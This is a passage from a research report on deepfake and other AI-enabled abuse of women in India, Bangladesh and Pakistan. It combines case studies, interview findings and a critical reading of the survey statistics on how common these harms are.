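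The man behind the account upgraded his methods as new tools came out. Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026), an investigation by the news outlet Decode with Tattle, traces the account to ten or twelve pictures made in 2018 or 2019 with an app that put a woman's face on other women's bodies. In BBC's *Deepfake deception*, police gave a later start, with the first uploads in May 2021. By 2022 he was paying for commercial services that generate pictures from a written description, and in 2023 he moved on to video. An officer told Decode the man had learned it all from YouTube and had begun out of suspicion and a wish for revenge. Then he found that the account could make money.

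Instagram carried the suggestive pictures, and paying subscribers could get explicit ones elsewhere. The suspect told investigators that someone contacted him in 2023, offered to promote the account, and encouraged him to make the picture that went viral, which showed Babydoll Archi beside an American adult film actress. News outlets profiled her as a real influencer. Police believe he earned about ₹1 million in the seven months before his arrest. He spent up to ₹60,000 a month on AI services, which even at the maximum would have left him more than half of that income before platform fees.

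The woman learned of the account from the news, and might never have found out about it if it had stayed small. Her family gave the police a two-paragraph complaint and some printouts, but could not name a suspect because they did not know who was responsible. Police had already seen speculation that Babydoll Archi was AI-generated, but nothing to suggest that the face belonged to a real person, so suspecting that the pictures were synthetic had not revealed that there was a victim.

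Meta, which owns Instagram, supplied the phone number and connection data behind the account. The police asked the woman whether she knew the man, and arrested him on 12 July 2025. Reports differ on how quickly they acted. The BBC dates the complaint to the night before the arrest, The Week's *Assam Man held for posting morphed pornographic pics videos of woman online* (2025) to the day of the arrest, and Decode to nine days before it.

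The suspect got bail on 11 September because the police had not filed charges within 60 days. By June 2026 the forensic report on his devices had still not arrived and the trial had not begun. The investigating officer complained that Linktree, which directed followers to the paid material, had given no help. While the suspect was in custody, a Telegram channel shared seven links to explicit videos under the woman's real name. A Babydoll Archi channel stayed on YouTube until Decode asked the company about it in 2026. The woman, who had once had political ambitions, withdrew from public life. Police told the BBC that she and her family were receiving counselling and doing better.

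There is good evidence that AI was used. Platform records connect the suspect to the account, police say he described his methods to them, and his own lawyer accepted that "the material may be AI". The trial will decide whether he is guilty, and his father says someone has framed him.

### A loan application and a flash of nudity

The ex-boyfriend in Assam started from private photographs, but a stranger can make such images with much less. In April 2025 a 31-year-old woman, also from Assam, downloaded a loan app and uploaded her tax identity card and a photograph, as the app required. Within days someone was threatening her with a nude picture made from that photograph. She refused to pay, and the sender forwarded the picture to her WhatsApp contacts. She then received sexually explicit calls from numbers she didn't know, which suggests that her own number was circulating as well. Loan apps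 often ask for access to a phone's contact list, which may be how the sender found her contacts.

She tried the official cybercrime helpline first and then Meri Trustline, which raised the case with WhatsApp. The company confirmed that it had acted, and the calls stopped. She never found out who ran the app. An officer in Assam's cybercrime unit told Decode that this kind of blackmail was increasing, but that police lacked the resources to pursue cases across state lines over loans as small as ₹1,500. The woman told the helpline's counsellors that some people may have suspected the picture was fake. She still felt as though she had been "involved in something dirty". She later stopped returning the helpline's calls.

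The picture was certainly fake and probably made with AI, but the use of AI is unproven because nobody caught the sender or found the software. A patient person could have made it by hand, though an undressing tool would be far quicker for a lender with many borrowers to threaten.

Some attackers don't ask for money. From late 2023, a network of anonymous accounts in Belgaum, in the southern state of Karnataka, targeted young women and girls whose Instagram videos were becoming popular. The network made AI nudes in bulk and inserted each one into the victim's own video as a flash brief enough that automated moderation was likely to miss it. It then tagged the victim so that the video reached her followers. One target, aged 16, found ten to fifteen accounts doing this. When Meri Trustline first reported the content, Instagram replied that the content broke none of its rules. Instagram later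 removed accounts, but new ones with slightly different names replaced them. The girl now posts on a private account.

### Blackmail through a man's sisters

In October 2025 a 19-year-old student in Faridabad, near Delhi, died by suicide after about two weeks of blackmail. His father told NDTV that someone had hacked his son's phone and used AI to make nude pictures of the student and his three sisters. The blackmailers wanted ₹20,000 to keep the images off the internet.

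The claim about AI comes from the family, and the accounts of who did it conflict. Free Press Journal's *Blackmailed With AI Deepfakes Of His Sisters* reports that police described two unidentified suspects, while The Federal reports that one of the two people named in the police case was the student's friend. A friend could have obtained family photographs without hacking anything.

The blackmailers threatened to expose one man's three sisters. A helpline that recorded only the caller's gender would log this as one male case, although the sisters were also victims and a leak would probably have hurt their standing at least as much as his.

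Police reported firmer evidence in a September 2026 sextortion case from Ghaziabad, another city near Delhi. Four men allegedly recorded an Indian living in Canada during a video call, made sexual videos from the recording and demanded $50,000. Police said they found AI-made sextortion videos on the suspects' phones, according to the AI Incident Database's *Cybercriminals in India*. The Faridabad case lacked this kind of evidence, but the Ghaziabad account still relies on police statements.

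### Politicians and an activist in Bangladesh

The most reliable findings on AI use come from Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking group. Its staff search the web for pictures that match still frames from a suspicious video. If they find the same dress, movements and background with a different woman's face, they know that someone has replaced the face. Replacing it by hand throughout a video would be extremely laborious, so AI is the only realistic explanation.

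On 30 July 2023 a video appeared on Facebook that seemed to show Nipun Roy Chowdhury, a leader of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), in a scene from a web series. Toma, in *Deepfake videos of politicians spreading on Facebook*, traced the scene to its source and identified the woman in it as the Indian actress Sohini Sarkar.

Deepfakes targeted Rumeen Farhana, a former BNP member of parliament, both before and after the general election of January 2024. A Facebook page called Bangla News Point posted one in May 2023. About a year later it posted another, in which she seemed to be making a TikTok video on an expressway, and which had more than 3.5 million views. In *Barrister Rumeen Farhana Falls Victim to Another Deepfake Video*, Tabasum traced the video to a singer's promotional clip. The fake had drawn about 33,000 reactions and the original 17,500. Another fake on the page was made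 from a dance video by the Bollywood star Madhuri Dixit. Facebook had flagged three of the page's five false posts about Farhana, but not the Dixit one.

None of these Farhana videos was explicit. They showed the barrister and politician dancing or singing for the camera, which can be damaging where voters expect women to be modest. There is no evidence that they changed any votes, and the BNP boycotted the January 2024 election anyway. A fake with a more obvious electoral purpose appeared on polling day, showing Nahid Niger, an independent candidate, announcing that she had withdrawn on the prime minister's instructions. Dismislab confirmed that this was a deepfake, according to The Daily Star's *Deepfake video targeting Gaibandha-1 candidate surfaces on Facebook*, but a correction on polling day has only hours to reach voters.

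Over about three months, from December 2024 to March 2025, a fake Facebook profile in the name of a student activist and model in Dhaka posted 133 deepfake videos. Tabasum, in *Bangladeshi Activist Targeted with Deepfake Videos, Violating Meta's Policies*, checked two of them closely and found that the bodies belonged to Indian content creators. The profile's five most popular videos had over 4.1 million views in total. The captions asked viewers for "stars", which Facebook converts into payments, so whoever ran the profile probably wanted money more than political damage.

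Many viewers believed the dancer was the activist, and some left comments calling for her to be raped. She told Dismislab that strangers asked her and her family odd questions about the videos whenever they went out. She had reported the videos and profiles to Facebook several times and was still waiting for a response. Private IT specialists had offered to remove everything for $100 to $150, more than she could afford. The profile was still active when Dismislab published its findings.

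IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* relays a study by Activate Rights, a non-profit, which found that people had used generative AI to make explicit images of women candidates in the February 2026 election. Women were only 4% of candidates but received a disproportionate share of the online abuse. This third-hand account of a pattern is weaker evidence of AI use than one video matched to its source.

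A campaign from the year before the vote is better documented. Between March and August 2025, Dismislab found 62 Facebook posts attacking Tasnim Jara, a physician and a leader of the new National Citizen Party. The posts had nearly 7.4 million views, according to The Business Standard's *Dismislab debunks sexualised posts, drug ads targeted at Tasnim Jara*. They mixed AI-made video with edited pictures, fake audio and invented news graphics, so not all 62 count as AI cases. Some used her face to advertise drugs, presumably because viewers trusted her as a doctor.

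Tabasum describes how two national dailies promoted a fact-check of one fake picture under headlines that didn't say it was fake. One read "Dr Tasnim Jara's photo in shorts goes viral". Anybody who saw only the headline would have thought the picture was real.

### A killing over a picture that may have had nothing to do with AI

In November 2023, an 18-year-old woman was shot dead in Kohistan, a district in north-western Pakistan, after pictures of her with a boy appeared online. Police arrested her father, his brother and two cousins, according to W24 (2023).

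Early reports said a jirga, or council of elders, had ordered the killing. A police officer later said in Aaj News' *Kohistan girl killed on orders of her family, not jirga* that relatives had made the decision at home. Officials also disagreed at first about the picture. Police called it visibly doctored, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Kohistan young woman killed over ‘doctored’ images* (2023). A provincial minister said the same in ARY News' *Viral pictures of Kohistan girl killed for honour were ‘fake’*, and said the posts came from fake accounts. Aaj News reported that the picture's authenticity was still unsettled.

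Nothing in these accounts points to AI. If police could see the editing with the naked eye, the forger probably used basic tools. Better tools may add little to the danger in a place where a crude fake, or a genuine picture, can already get a woman killed. Dawn (2023) described an earlier case from the same area, in which a video of girls cheering for a dancing boy spread in 2011, years before deepfakes existed. All five women in it were allegedly killed on a jirga's orders, along with four of the boy's brothers.

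## Interviews and workshops with survivors and practitioners

The pictures that preceded the killing in Kohistan showed a young woman with a boy. Interviews with survivors help explain why such a picture can be so dangerous. In three recent studies, researchers asked survivors, or professionals who deal with their cases, what happens after a picture spreads. These studies can show how the harm works inside a family or workplace, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose people for their experience and not at random.

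The most detailed source is Chayn's *Explicit Harms of Non-Explicit Images* (2026), which covers Pakistan and Pakistanis abroad. *Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with professionals in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. In India, the women's rights groups Breakthrough and Equality Now published survivors' accounts in November 2025. The Indian women's magazine eShe summarises them in *Girija Oak’s AI-morphed photos yet another example of how India’s online spaces*.

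| Study | Who took part | Where | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chayn | 32 survivors, 18 community participants, 14 experts | Pakistan and the diaspora | Most women now living in villages; Hindu women |
| Gamage and colleagues | 49 journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers, activists and others | Sri Lanka (15), India (22), Bangladesh (12) | Rural, elderly and low-literacy people |
| Breakthrough and Equality Now | Survivors, lawyers, cybercrime police, academics | Five or more Indian cities | eShe gives no numbers |

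Chayn held its interviews between July 2025 and February 2026. Most took about an hour by video call, in English, Urdu or Punjabi, and some people answered by voice note. Chayn found participants through an open call, its own contacts, and people it had already interviewed. DRF helped to spread the call, so women who had found a helpline are probably overrepresented in the sample. (Chayn's *Not Just Nudes*, a shorter web version, mistakenly refers to "over 60 survivors". That is roughly the total number of participants, half of whom were survivors.) Most of the names below are pseudonyms.

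### How an ordinary picture does harm

Jahan Ara was 17 and studying for her school-leaving exams in Peshawar when a Facebook page published photographs of 150 girls, describing them all as students of a local university. She didn't attend it. Somebody had photographed her without her knowledge at a friend's wedding, in modest clothes and with other women, and put the picture in a shared album. For weeks she checked the page up to ten times a day to read the comments. According to Chayn, she reported it to Facebook but went no further because she expected people to ask why she had uploaded the picture.

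The women in the study agreed that viewers judge such a picture by what it seems to show about a woman's conduct. They look at who is beside her, where she is, how late it is and what she is wearing. A photograph with one man is worse than one with a group. A selfie in a bedroom is suspect even if she is fully dressed, and so is a picture from a Lahore bowling alley known as a place for dates. One woman in Lyari, a district of Karachi, said that even talking to her own brother in the street was a risk, because passers-by might not know who he was.

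The damage then spreads through the family. In the households Chayn describes, the whole family shares its honour, so a daughter's picture can make it hard for her father to face his colleagues or for her sister to marry. Parents who don't object to the picture may still punish her because they worry about *log kya kahein gay* ("what will people say?"). Cousins, aunts and in-laws often police women's accounts and send screenshots to the parents.

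This gives a blackmailer a lot of power with only a picture he shouldn't have and one relative's phone number. The picture doesn't have to be a nude or reach a large audience, and the relative doesn't have to be online. A former partner of Ifrah, who now lives in Canada, printed yoga selfies from her private Instagram account and sent them to her parents.

The share of such cases that involve no explicit picture is unknown. The only estimate, about 80%, has an uncertain origin. Chayn attributes it to Rida, an NGO worker, in the web version, and to Zarghuna, a survivor who had volunteered with women's organisations, in the full report. It is best treated as one person's impression of one set of cases. DRF's case counts can't confirm it, partly because the helpline's staff also class some clothed pictures as intimate. An analyst there told Chayn that they do this when somebody has added a sexual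 song, caption or emojis.

A voice recording can have the same effect as a picture. Zarghuna, who is from Balochistan, said that a voice note of hers on a man's phone would count as intimate where she lives, because men outside the family are not supposed to hear a woman's voice. If so, a voice clone could be used there for blackmail as well as fraud, and a few affectionate sentences to a man the woman has never met would be enough. This is an inference from Zarghuna's remark, and she did not describe such a case. Ifrah recalled students doing something similar with text, faking conversations by renaming a contact, rewriting the messages and taking a screenshot.

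AI therefore adds to methods that already work, mainly because it can show a woman in a place or in company where she has never been. In Sejal, in *Gendered Realities*, an interview series from the Indian rural news outlet Khabar Lahariya, the technology researcher Rohini Lakshané gives the example of a fabricated picture of a woman drinking alcohol. She also mentions advert-making services that let a user upload two people's photographs and choose a template in which they hug. A nudity filter would miss both. AI also makes threats more believable. In the cases behind the 80% estimate, men holding an ordinary photograph threatened to turn it into a deepfake unless the woman gave them money or sex.

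Older techniques are still enough for many abusers. Mahnoor, from Multan, is the woman whose husband's brothers reached the police station before she did. Her husband had copied the pictures on her phone, cut out her face and placed it next to male colleagues, friends and students. The most revealing picture he found was a selfie she had taken alone in her bedroom, wearing a sleeveless top. He sent the pictures to her father, uncles and brother-in-law, and her relationship with her father and brothers has not recovered.

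### What happened to the women

Some of the people Chayn interviewed described consequences they had suffered themselves. Afreen, a transgender woman in Karachi, gave up a degree after three years because of harassment on campus, which began when somebody leaked pictures from before her transition. She started again in another city. One family paid a blackmailer 5,000 rupees, and he later raised his demand to 100,000. Several women had thought about suicide, and others described weeks of bleeding, fainting or not sleeping.

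Other accounts are second-hand. A participant from Balochistan knew of a student who was smoking in the background of another girl's video. The student's father saw the clip, and she never returned to university. Ifrah had a friend at a leading university in Lahore whose family married her to a cousin after an incident. A woman who had worked in a hospital in Quetta remembered patients with severe bruises who were too frightened to say that a father, brother or husband had hit them, though she could not always have known whether a picture was the reason.

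Other accounts are predictions, which don't always come true. A boy in Balochistan blackmailed a young woman, Zarnaz, with nude pictures that he had fabricated from a photograph passed on by her friend. She imagined her father taking her out of education and arranging a marriage. Her father did not beat her, and he told her to come to him or her mother if anything similar happened. Her mother and sister did beat her, after her brother had attacked a boy for standing next to her in a photograph. Even a mistaken fear is useful to a blackmailer, because the victim only has to believe it until she pays.

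The DRF analyst told Chayn that the consequences can be just as bad when a picture isn't explicit. The interviews support this, but they don't show that ordinary pictures do as much harm on average, because women whose families weren't bothered by a clothed photograph have little reason to call a helpline or volunteer for a study about abuse. The interviews are also biased in the other direction, because women whose relatives have confined or killed them can't take part.

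It is also unclear who the abusers tend to be. DRF's Nighat Dad told Chayn that survivors used to know who was behind the abuse, but many cases now involve anonymous accounts and strangers who disappear after getting what they want. An anonymous sender may still be someone the victim knows. Someone sent Ifrah's parents photographs of her with a running commentary on her movements, and she eventually realised it was a cousin who wanted to marry her.

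The Indian accounts also describe abuse that moves between the internet and offline life. A journalist in Kerala had already faced abuse online when somebody wrote her phone number on the walls of public toilets and claimed she was available for sex. She told the researchers that she then received two to three thousand calls a day, according to eShe. Survivors in the same study also reported digitally altered pictures, but eShe doesn't say how many of these involved AI.

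### What professionals saw in three countries

Gamage and colleagues worked with people who see many cases but are mostly not victims themselves. They ran one online workshop of about three hours in each country between April and September 2025, recruiting participants through a University of Colombo laboratory's contacts and then through referrals. After a warm-up exercise in spotting fakes, participants described incidents they had encountered in their lives or work. Small groups then discussed a fictional crisis, including what would happen next and what would get in the way. In the Bangladeshi scenario, a fake pornographic video of a journalist circulates on Telegram and Facebook, and she turns to the police, a lawyer and a civil society organisation. Finally, participants designed remedies on a shared whiteboard and voted on them.

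Four patterns came up in all three countries:

- Women, especially those in public roles, were the main targets.
- Platforms handled harmful content in South Asian languages badly.
- Victims could not in practice get help from the law, regulators or platforms, and relied on informal networks.
- Participants preferred remedies that communities run themselves to technical fixes designed elsewhere.

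The first pattern agrees with the helpline records but does not independently confirm a rate, because the organisers had invited feminist advocates and lawyers who represent women, and they naturally talked about women. The third pattern is more informative, because victims turn to people like the participants. A Bangladeshi lawyer said there was no platform contact to be found for removal requests. Women's groups in Bangladesh had set up peer support over encrypted channels, which participants thought safer than reporting officially.

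Participants' main worries differed by country. In Sri Lanka, they were elections and ethnic violence, including fakes of women candidates that could frighten them into silence and fakes that show a member of one community insulting another. In India, participants talked about the number of languages, the 2024 election, and videos of fake doctors. One patient had reportedly stopped taking prescribed medicine because of such a video. In Bangladesh, the discussion centred on abuse of women, including fake pornography and extortion, and participants thought that queer people, indigenous women and rural women had the fewest places to seek help.

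Some of these differences probably reflect who was invited. The Indian workshop had fact-checkers, who spend elections checking political clips, and the Bangladeshi one had lawyers, feminists and students. Each workshop had only 12 to 22 people, so inviting a few different people could have changed the emphasis. The comparison is also unclear about distrust of AI tools, which Gamage and colleagues describe as largely absent outside India but then call a primary theme in Bangladesh.

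Legal reform came first in the voting in all three countries, and media and digital literacy came second. This is hard to reconcile with the fourth pattern, since only a government can pass a law. Participants most likely wanted the state to provide the law and local groups to control the tools and the support. The voting may also have depended on how the session was set up. Facilitators had loosely organised it around law, literacy and technology, so victim support, which participants raised themselves, was not a heading at the start. Gamage and colleagues report the order of the results but not the number of votes.

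Participants pointed out that people believe a video because a relative or religious leader sent it, whatever they know about AI. So they did not see literacy mainly as teaching individuals to spot fakes, and wanted trusted local people who could check what others are sent. Lakshané told Sejal that training can also backfire, because if someone who has been trained is harmed anyway, others say that she knew what to do and should have done it.

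The discussions, as Gamage and colleagues report them, don't cover the cloning of relatives' voices. Voice clones came up as a tool of Indian election campaigns, and financial scams came up alongside fake celebrity endorsements. The other two studies are about images and harassment. So almost everything researchers have learned from survivors about shame and family relates to images, and it may not apply to a woman who has lost her household's savings to a voice-cloning scam.

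### When proving a picture fake helps

For several reasons, survivors and lawyers in Chayn's study doubted that proving a picture is fake would help, even if the harm comes from what people think it shows.

Hina, a human rights lawyer in Islamabad, said that a stranger who sees a fake won't know it is fake. A correction would help if it reached the people who had seen the picture, but that is difficult when they are in private WhatsApp groups. Dad raised a more serious problem. She said that survivors have given up explaining that a picture is AI-made, because people like to believe that women are at fault. These viewers would dismiss a correction even if they read it.

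Proof that a picture is fake can also fail to help the woman shown. Sadia, a survivor in Karachi, said that in her community it was disgraceful for a woman to "go viral", whether or not she had any choice in it. A family there can accept that the picture is fake and still be ashamed that people are talking about their daughter. Publishing the proof may make things worse, because more people will hear about the picture.

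The strongest example on the other side involves real images. A house helper in Lahore had sent intimate pictures to a man during a relationship, and when it ended he passed them around their social circle. Her employer, who works in AI policy, advised her to tell everybody that he was a liar who had made them with AI. People believed her without proof. Chayn heard the story second-hand and it is only one case, but it shows that doubt alone can sometimes be enough to discredit real images. It probably helped that the circle was small, the man had an obvious grudge, and the woman had somebody confident to advise her.

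Other women also see that AI fakes make it easier to deny real pictures. Samina, in Karachi, keeps private pictures in a locked folder and plans to call them AI-generated if they ever leak. Komal, in Malaysia, wants to teach girls in conservative areas to make the same claim, if only to gain time. This defence would fail if a suspicious brother had an accurate detector. Doubt about what is real also protects people who have done wrong. Indian participants told Gamage and colleagues that politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, and an abusive husband could do the same with a recording of his threats.

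What proof is worth depends on who has to be convinced.

A supportive relative may not need proof that an image is fake. When somebody sent a manipulated image of Rimsha, in Lahore, to her brother, he told her it wasn't AI-generated and thought she had made a mistake, but he stood by her and urged her to file a complaint. A relative who already believes the worst may not accept any proof. Proof should matter most to those in between, such as a father who believes his daughter but needs something to tell her future in-laws.

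Employers and universities can investigate, so evidence is more likely to count with them, but it may come too late. When Mahnoor was about to take up a university position, her husband sent anonymous allegations to her chairman, her colleagues and the vice chancellor. The university froze her pay and opened an investigation. It cleared her, but by then she had lost the position. A rule that kept the position open until the investigation ended would have helped her more than a better way of checking the allegations. Another Pakistani university acted against the abuser. When a student threatened to leak private photographs, staff traced his device, confiscated his phone and laptop, and had the files deleted, a response that did not depend on whether the pictures were real.

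Proof that an image is fake removes one reason police give for blaming the victim. Police in Islamabad told Sana that she was at fault for having shared intimate pictures with the partner who later posted them. They couldn't say that to a woman who had never posed for such pictures, but they might still blame her for being online. eShe reports that an Indian officer told a survivor that her safety was her own responsibility and that she could delete her account. If the woman in the picture is clothed, officers may not think there is an offence to investigate, whether or not the picture is fake. Forensic proof is also slow, as the Babydoll Archi case showed.

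On this evidence, proof of fakery helps most when it comes early, reaches a small circle willing to believe the woman, and answers the accusation against her. It helps least when the accusation is that people are talking about her. Researchers could test this by telling people in the relevant communities about a woman whose picture has spread, varying at random whether the picture is nude or clothed and whether the police have declared it fake. They could then ask whether the listener would employ her, or let a son marry her sister. If a declaration of fakery changed the answers for the nude picture but not for the clothed one, better detection would help victims shown nude much more than those shown clothed.

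### Withdrawing from the internet

All three studies describe victims who withdraw. eShe reports that many of the Indian survivors went offline altogether. Participants in Bangladesh told Gamage and colleagues about clients who withdrew socially, but did not say whether this meant going offline. Chayn's interviews give the most detail about how it happens. Mahnoor deleted her Instagram account because her husband insisted, and she stayed away for four or five years, well past the divorce. She has now opened a new account but posted nothing. Nargis, a poet from Balochistan, left for two or three years after people attacked her political writing and circulated manipulated pictures of her. She came back without showing her face.

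Some women withdraw by choice and others because a relative takes the phone. Zarghuna expected to lose all her devices if a picture of her leaked. Returning is not always a free choice either. An artist from Lahore made her Instagram account public again because galleries needed to share her posts, though she was still afraid. Nabiha, also from Lahore, went back under her own name and picture after her father promised to deal with the man blackmailing her.

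Women who withdraw from social media lose more than contact and work. A former employee of a technology company told Chayn that a woman who deactivates her account can no longer watch what the abuser posts or report it. Withdrawing also gives women little protection. The homemaker in Dibrugarh whose face was used for Babydoll Archi had no social media accounts, and Jahan Ara had not uploaded the photograph that the Facebook page used.

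None of this shows that AI is driving women offline. Mahnoor's husband used cropped photographs, Nargis's critics were angry about what she wrote, and Balochi women used men's names on Facebook when it was new there. AI may well have made the problem worse. Women could once limit their risk by posting only modest pictures, but an undressing tool needs just one clear photograph, so posting even one modest picture is no longer safe. If this is affecting behaviour, the first sign should be women removing ordinary profile pictures rather than giving up the internet. The number of women online could keep growing, as it has in Pakistan, while fewer of them show their faces.

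To test this, researchers would need to know what women posted before any abuse. They could follow a large group over several years and compare women targeted with AI fakes, women whose real pictures leaked, women who suffered other online abuse, and women who suffered none. A difference between the first two groups would suggest an effect specific to AI, provided the women were similar beforehand. This would still miss women who have never been targets but have heard what the tools can do. To study them, researchers could use a sudden change in access, such as one country blocking a popular undressing bot while its neighbour does not, and see whether women in the first country put their photographs back up.

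## Surveys of how common the harms are

Unlike interviews and complaint records, a survey can show how many people these harms affect if the researchers choose respondents at random and ask them questions they can answer. Most of the figures cited for AI abuse in South Asia were not produced this way. The surveys with the best samples asked about sexual abuse, so there is still no reliable figure for how many people in the region have lost money to voice-cloning scams.

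### The 47% figure for voice scams

In April 2023 the security company McAfee hired a research firm to email people an invitation to an online questionnaire. It was completed by 7,054 adults in seven countries, including 1,010 in India. Asked "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?", 47% of the Indian respondents said yes, compared with 25% across all seven countries, according to McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023).

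The 47% combines the 20% of respondents who said they had experienced an AI voice scam with the 27% who said somebody they knew had. News coverage soon dropped this distinction. Firstpost's *Artificial Imposter* carried a headline that 47% of Indian phone users "have experienced" AI voice scams. The respondents were people who answer online questionnaires, not a sample of phone users.

A survey that asks whether a scammer has targeted respondents or anyone they know can count the same incident many times, because everyone who heard about it can say yes. Suppose each person has an independent probability *p* of having been targeted, and each respondent would hear about a scam on any of 20 friends and relatives. The probability that a scammer has targeted at least one of these 21 people, including the respondent, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^21. If *p* is only 3%, about 47% of respondents would say yes.

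The result depends heavily on how many people's troubles a respondent would hear about.

| Acquaintances whose scams a respondent would hear about | True rate that produces 47% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 1.2% |

In reality scams cluster, since a gang that has one family's contacts will probably try several relatives. Clustering means fewer respondents know a victim at any given rate of victimisation, so the true rates would be somewhat higher than those in the table.

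The share who said it had happened to them, 20%, is more informative, and it doesn't fit a true rate of 3%. At that rate, about 3% should have said it happened to them and 44% that it happened only to somebody else. A true rate of 20% doesn't fit either. If respondents would hear about a scam on any of 20 acquaintances, 99% should have said it had happened to them or someone they knew. The two answers are consistent only if people hear about scams on roughly two others, or if many of the 20% were wrong about what had happened to them.

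Error seems more likely. McAfee said it saw the threat emerge in the first months of 2023, so a fifth of its Indian respondents would have had to encounter it almost immediately. Business Standard's *Artificial Imposter* reports that 38% of the Indians thought they couldn't tell a cloned voice from a real one, and another 31% didn't know whether they could. Someone who had received an ordinary impostor's call or a recorded sales call could easily have said yes by mistake.

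The reported losses are even harder to believe. Free Press Journal's *AI-fake voice scams hit almost 50% Indians surveyed by McAfee* reports that 83% of the Indian victims had lost money, "with 48 per cent losing over Rs 50,000". Even if the 48% applies only to those who lost something, about 8% of all the Indian respondents had lost more than ₹50,000 to a cloned voice. At that rate, a group of 2.6 million adults would have lost over ₹10 billion. NDTV reported about the same total for all cyber fraud over more than four years in Madhya Pradesh, a state of more than 70 million people. Many victims never report their losses, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size.

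McAfee sells scam protection, and the same publication suggests identity monitoring services to its readers, so the company had little reason to ask a narrower question. McAfee (2026) used a newer poll of 7,592 adults in the same seven countries, taken in November 2025. It was also online, so it leaves out people who are not on the internet.

### A smaller survey of scams in India

In a GSMA survey of about 500 Indian adults, 10% believed that an AI-enabled scam had targeted them personally (Falvey and Hackwood, *India Consumer Scam Report 2025*, 2025). That is half of McAfee's figure for voice scams alone two years earlier, even though it covers any use of AI, including well-written phishing messages. GSMA's figure should be the higher one, because it covers a broader category and the share of people who have ever encountered a scam should grow with time. Sampling error would put the 10%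 between 7% and 13%, which doesn't explain the difference.

The 10% figure also reflects what people believe, and it could be too high or too low. People blame AI for scams that didn't use it, and someone fooled by an AI clone of a bank officer may never suspect that AI was involved.

Of the respondents, 53% said they had been scammed at some point. The most common type was online shopping fraud (32%), followed by fake job offers, payment-link or QR-code scams, and account takeovers, at 30% each. Voice calls played a part for 32% of victims, compared with 46% for messaging apps and 37% for text messages. Falvey and Hackwood don't list scams in which the caller poses as a relative in distress as a type, so a case like the one in Indore could be recorded under payment links, impersonation or no type.

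Only 14% of the victims had not reported the scam to anyone. Others had gone to platforms (46%), banks or e-wallets (40%), the police (37%) and their phone or internet company (33%), and many had tried more than one. But they rated how well these organisations protect people far lower than respondents did in six South-East Asian countries that Falvey and Hackwood also surveyed. People who expect little help may still report a scam when it is easy, and reporting to a platform can take a few taps. This probably doesn't apply to a woman who would have to explain the loss at home before she could visit a police station.

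Falvey and Hackwood used quotas to make their sample resemble the adult population, but quotas can't bring in people who are offline. That probably excludes many rural Indian women, more than four in ten of whom had not used the internet in the previous three months. Falvey and Hackwood also don't publish any results by sex.

### Women in public life

Two UN Women publications with the main title *Tipping point* use the same survey. The questionnaire ran from late August to mid-November 2025 and went out through the networks of UN Women, UNESCO and a journalists' organisation, and some recipients passed it on. The 641 women who completed it came from 119 countries and were mostly activists, journalists and writers.

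*Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% of the women surveyed had experienced online violence in their work. Of the 558 who answered a question about AI, 23.8% said that, to the best of their knowledge, some of the abuse had involved AI. The share was 30% among writers and other public communicators and 19% among journalists.

*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) focuses on images and on what the women did next. It found that 6% reported deepfakes or manipulated pictures of themselves, and 12% said someone had shared personal images of them without consent. About 130 women said AI was involved in their abuse, but only about 40 reported a deepfake or other manipulated image of themselves. The rest may have meant automated accounts or machine-written insults. The 24% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often women in public life face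 synthetic images.

Online violence of any kind had led 41% to censor themselves on social media and 19% to do so at work. A quarter had reported an incident to the police. Of those, 10% (about 16 women in the worldwide sample) said it had led to charges, and 24% felt that the police had blamed them.

Posetti and colleagues also compare the women journalists they surveyed with those in a similar 2020 survey. The share who censored themselves on social media rose from 30% to 45%, and the share who had gone to the police rose from 11% to 22%. They call both changes statistically significant, but their test assumes random samples. Part of the increases could come from differences in who received the survey link, and they describe the results as "not generalizable".

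Neither publication gives results for South Asia. The survey reached 641 women in 119 countries, an average of about five per country, and the questionnaire was available in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. One Indian environmental journalist does describe being called a traitor in thousands of WhatsApp forwards, after which local activists confronted the journalist's relatives, but the account doesn't mention AI.

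The Irish Examiner's *Women in public life facing increasingly sophisticated forms of online violence* changed the numbers again by applying the 6% to "more than 1,500 women". The 1,588 valid responses included men and people who didn't finish the survey.

### Percentages with no country attached

The detection company pi-labs says that deepfake content targeting women has increased by 900%. MediaNews4U reports that the rise took place "in recent years" but gives no starting date, number of deepfakes or country, so the claim cannot be checked. A 900% rise is a tenfold increase, which could be from 20 to 200 or from 20,000 to 200,000.

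The company's claim that 62% of deepfake abuse cases involving women go unreported is a global figure, but the word "globally" appears only in the article's text, not in its headline. The article also includes Indian findings about online harassment in general, such as that more than a third of the women who face it take no action. A reader could easily mistake all of these for Indian figures on deepfakes.

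Babar takes the claim that over 90% of deepfakes are pornographic from a 2023 report, *State of Deepfakes*, which said that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography were women. Pi-labs says that "almost 98% of deepfake pornography targets women", which seems to mix up the two figures. The 99% in Cerise and colleagues' paper for UN Women is very probably the report's figure.

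These percentages count videos posted online, not victims. A celebrity who appears in a thousand fake videos adds a thousand to the count, while a student whose fake nude went around a WhatsApp group adds nothing, because her picture is a still and the group is private. The figures aren't specific to India, and they can't show what share of women anywhere have been targeted. They are decent evidence that public deepfake pornography overwhelmingly depicts women.

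KPMG's *Deepfake* (2024) reports that deepfakes rose 280% in India between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, and 2,800% in China. It discusses this growth alongside online gaming, marketplaces, financial technology and cryptocurrency, so the data may come from fake faces caught in identity checks. If so, they reflect attempts to open fraudulent accounts, not abuse of women. KPMG also cites a newspaper report of a McAfee finding that 75% of Indians had seen deepfake content in the past year. That figure would include people who had seen only harmless deepfakes, such as joke videos of film stars.

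### The survey that reached rural women

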